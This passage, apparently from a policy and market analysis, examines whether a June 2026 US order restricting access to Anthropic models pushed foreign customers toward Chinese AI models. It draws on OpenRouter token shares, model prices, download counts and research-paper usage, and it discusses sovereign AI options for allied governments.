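| July 2026 | Closed models from four US companies | 23% | Taboga |

The January and February 2026 figures are hard to reconcile, since American closed models could hardly have fallen from 62% to below 39% in five weeks. Most likely, the 61% covers only the most-used models, as Graylin and Rosenwasser's wording suggests, and the Chinese share of all traffic in February would then be lower than 61%. The 77% left over from Taboga's 23% includes American open-weight models and models from other countries as well as Chinese ones.

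Other sources also put the change before June. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, reports that Chinese models passed American ones in the first half of March. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found in mid-April that Chinese companies had more than half of the tokens among the nine largest vendors. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, instead describes Chinese open models as growing from a small fraction to over 50% since March. That would allow for a larger effect in June, but it doesn't fit the other counts.

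Total traffic also shows no rush to OpenRouter after the order. The Korean news site Digital Today reports that OpenRouter processed 47.1 trillion tokens in the week ending 15 June, up from 44.6 trillion the week before. Together with Taboga's weekly totals of 7.5 trillion in January and 58 trillion in late July, this implies that traffic grew roughly 10% a week up to mid-June and 3 to 4% a week afterwards. The two sources may count slightly differently, and total traffic does not show how usage was divided. Still, growth should have sped up if thousands of worried customers had come to OpenRouter to replace Claude.

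The order also took little away from OpenRouter's users. Commerce did not restrict any of the Anthropic models in the top ten that Digital Today lists for June (Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4). Any effect would have come mainly from fear of another order.

OpenRouter's data probably understates the use of American models, because it leaves out people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps and businesses that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud platform. It also omits anyone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines, which probably understates the use of Chinese models. OpenRouter's users can switch models more easily than most customers because they don't have to sign a new contract.

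Tokens aren't money, either. Codesota points out that some vendors charge 10 to 30 times as much per token as others. Suppose Chinese models process 61% of tokens and all the other models cost ten times as much. The Chinese share of spending would be

61 / (61 + 39 × 10) ≈ 14%.

At thirty times the price, it would be about 5%. Real prices vary more, but a company can lose most of the tokens on OpenRouter and still keep most of the revenue.

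### How much price explains

Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, compares the prices of the main models in July 2026. Some models write much longer answers than others, so the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index is a better guide than the price per token.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (US, closed) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
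| Claude Opus 4.8 (US, closed) | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (US, closed) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 (US, closed) | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

GLM-5.2 cost about an eighth as much to run as Fable 5, so a customer who switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 in June could have been worried about US restrictions, price, or both. American companies have also been moving work to Chinese models to save money, according to Taboga. Those companies have no reason to fear a ban on foreigners, so their switching is the best evidence that price would have driven much of the change even without a US government order.

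But Chinese models were also cheap in 2025, when customers mostly stayed with American ones. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of tokens, at an average of $1.86 per million compared with $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. So something other than price must have changed by early 2026.

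The growth in Chinese models' traffic plausibly comes from the type of work they are used for. Gülen attributes it mainly to programming and agents. An agent may read and rewrite files hundreds of times to finish one job, so a price difference that hardly matters for a short chat becomes large. One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Customers on a flat-rate plan have little reason to care what a token costs, and Digital Today links the gap to several American companies moving away from such plans around the same time.

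Price probably explains most of the rise, once Chinese models became good enough at this kind of work. It doesn't fully explain why customers chose Chinese models, since Grok 4.5 was slightly cheaper to run than GLM-5.2. Demand for Kimi K3 is also hard to explain by price alone. The model cost only 29% less to run than GPT-5.6 Sol and answered at about half the speed, yet so many people wanted it that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days. Some of those customers may have wanted a model that Washington couldn't switch off, but they may just as well have wanted to try the strongest new Chinese model.

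### Downloads and scientific papers

Downloads of Chinese models rose even earlier. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama in September 2025 to become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. That month, 63% of new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. By mid-2026, Qwen alone had passed a billion downloads and was the base for about 40% of new modified models, according to National Law Review.

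Fear of losing access can't explain why developers moved from Llama to Qwen, because Llama's weights couldn't be revoked either. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because one company's automated systems may download the same file every day while another company downloads it once and serves a million customers. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that no central source can show how far open models have spread.

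Scientific papers give a better idea of who uses Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 that used a language model between January 2023 and June 2026. It used trained classifiers to exclude models that were only mentioned. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. The share using Qwen, a Chinese family, reached 22.0%, while Llama's fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

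Much of this growth took place in China. After adjusting for differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates the share that used each kind of model in 2026:

| Authors of the paper | Used a Chinese open-weight model | Used another open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Outside China, researchers who chose an open-weight model still picked a non-Chinese one about twice as often as a Chinese one. This is a useful corrective to OpenRouter's figures, though scientists aren't typical customers.

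The study's data can't show the effect of the June order, because they end that month and papers take months to write and publish. But they hint at what a long restriction might do. In mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell, researchers use Chinese models about four times as often as researchers elsewhere do. Language, familiarity and government policy would also favour Chinese models there, so the refusal to sell explains at most part of the difference, and how much is unknown.

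### Why allied states can't simply build their own

For Woodward and Rogoyski, the main lesson of June is that an ally can lose access to a model in days, faster than any government can buy a replacement. They also worry that Washington can restore access to some countries first and ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted such limits in its AI partnership with the US. Until its access is restored, a country may have to defend itself without a model that its enemies still use.

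The obvious response for foreign governments is to build AI that their own country controls, which they call sovereign AI, but this is hard to do at the frontier. The US and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier models, and all 50 of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs as much electricity as a small city. The cost of a frontier training run has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, if a country took two years to build a data centre, a frontier run would cost almost six times as much by the time the centre opened.

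A determined country could still build something like last year's best model, because the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves about every eight months. But Chinese developers give away models that trail the best US ones by about six months, so building one makes sense mainly for a government that doesn't trust Chinese weights or expects the supply to end.

Even Britain, a wealthy country with strong researchers, has far less computing power than frontier training requires. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. DeepMind, the best-known AI laboratory founded in London, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can buy servers, testing and skilled staff, but can secure continued access to American models only through diplomacy.

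They propose several layers of protection, most of which cost far less than training a frontier model.

| Layer | What a government would do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Negotiate published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies | Mainly diplomatic |
| Domestic servers | Run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
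| National models | Fine-tune open-weight models for local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and staff | Check what models can do and train people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Shared capacity | Pool computing power with neighbouring countries | Depends on the partners |

An electricity company might use Claude, keep a contract with a second supplier, store an open-weight model on servers in its own country, and regularly practise switching to that model. Woodward and Rogoyski want the model stored locally because someone could also cut off a website or hosting company that distributes it. They add that basic security still protects a country with little money better than any spending on models.

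This advice is sensible even for a government that thinks the June order was a one-off, because a second supplier also helps if the first has an outage or goes bankrupt. Similarly, a June 2026 presidential memorandum directs American national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect repeated restrictions to drive allies away faster, and compare AI with satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, partly because the US could deny access to GPS. But a developer can often change language models in an afternoon, while Europe had to launch satellites. Customers can therefore leave more quickly after an order and return more easily. Governments that build servers and train staff around another supplier's models will be slower to return.

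### National models with Chinese foundations

Several governments have already based their models on Chinese weights. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, Singapore's SEA-LION and Rio de Janeiro's model all build on Qwen. Neither Graylin and Rosenwasser nor National Law Review shows that the Emirates or Singapore chose Qwen because of American restrictions.

A government that builds on Qwen still depends on Alibaba for the next version, and its model may inherit flaws or political bias from the original training. South Korea reportedly dropped Naver, a large Korean internet company, from its national programme because Naver had relied on parts that other developers had trained. Governments that want weights nobody can revoke can also choose American models. According to National Law Review, more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model use an American one.

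Some governments remain wary of Chinese AI. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule that July. Taboga notes that such bans are better suited to hosted services than to open-weight models that a ministry runs on its own servers.

### American sales and Chinese supply

The four American companies kept growing after June. Their closed models processed 13.2 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in late July, almost three times as many as in January, even though their share had fallen sharply. Their revenue also kept growing. This makes it hard to argue that the order caused a mass departure of customers. But the totals combine American and foreign customers, and fast growth can hide many departures, so smaller losses are still possible.

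Taboga gives several reasons why businesses stay with closed US models. They buy a complete service, including software tools, fast servers, support and a company they can hold liable if something goes wrong, none of which comes with a downloaded model. Banks, hospitals and public authorities in particular need a supplier that can sign a contract about how it handles their data. Foreign governments that want to leave American AI may need much longer to do so than a developer switching models on OpenRouter.

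The supply of Chinese models is uncertain too. Beijing's draft Announcement 48 could hold back future weights, and in December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues already warned that the government's support for open models might not last. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing could change course if, for example, someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. A foreign customer who moves from Claude to a hosted Chinese model therefore depends on Beijing instead of Washington for continued access.

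### Separating the order from the price

Public figures don't show where OpenRouter's customers live, but the company and the large cloud platforms could probably work this out from billing records. They could then compare how much foreign and American customers increased their use of Chinese models. If F is the Chinese share among foreign customers and A is the share among Americans, a rough estimate of the order's effect is

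(F after − F before) − (A after − A before).

In an invented example, the foreign share rises from 50% to 62% and the American share from 50% to 58%, which would suggest that the order added four percentage points to the foreign share. Subtracting the American rise from the foreign one removes most of the effect of prices and new models, which were the same for both groups. The comparison works only if the two shares had been changing at similar rates before June. It should also use data from after 1 July, because Americans lost Fable 5 during the outage too.

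Where foreign customers went would help explain why they left. If they moved from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google, they were probably reacting to trouble at Anthropic. If they left all American closed models at similar rates, they were more likely worried about US government policy.

Where foreign customers run Chinese models can indicate why they chose them. A company that only wants to save money can use Kimi K3 through an American host, but one that fears an American order restricting access has reason to prefer its own servers or a host outside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July survey of start-ups backed by the American investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of respondents did most of their work with open-weight models, mainly on their own hardware or through American hosts. If foreign companies also mostly choose American hosts, price is probably the stronger motive.

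Governments' responses will take longer to measure because ministries may sign contracts that last several years. Their tender documents could show whether they have started to require a second supplier, locally stored weights or a guarantee against foreign shutdowns. Those requirements would be better evidence of lost trust than a month of token counts, because a government that only wants a cheaper model has little reason to pay for a fallback.
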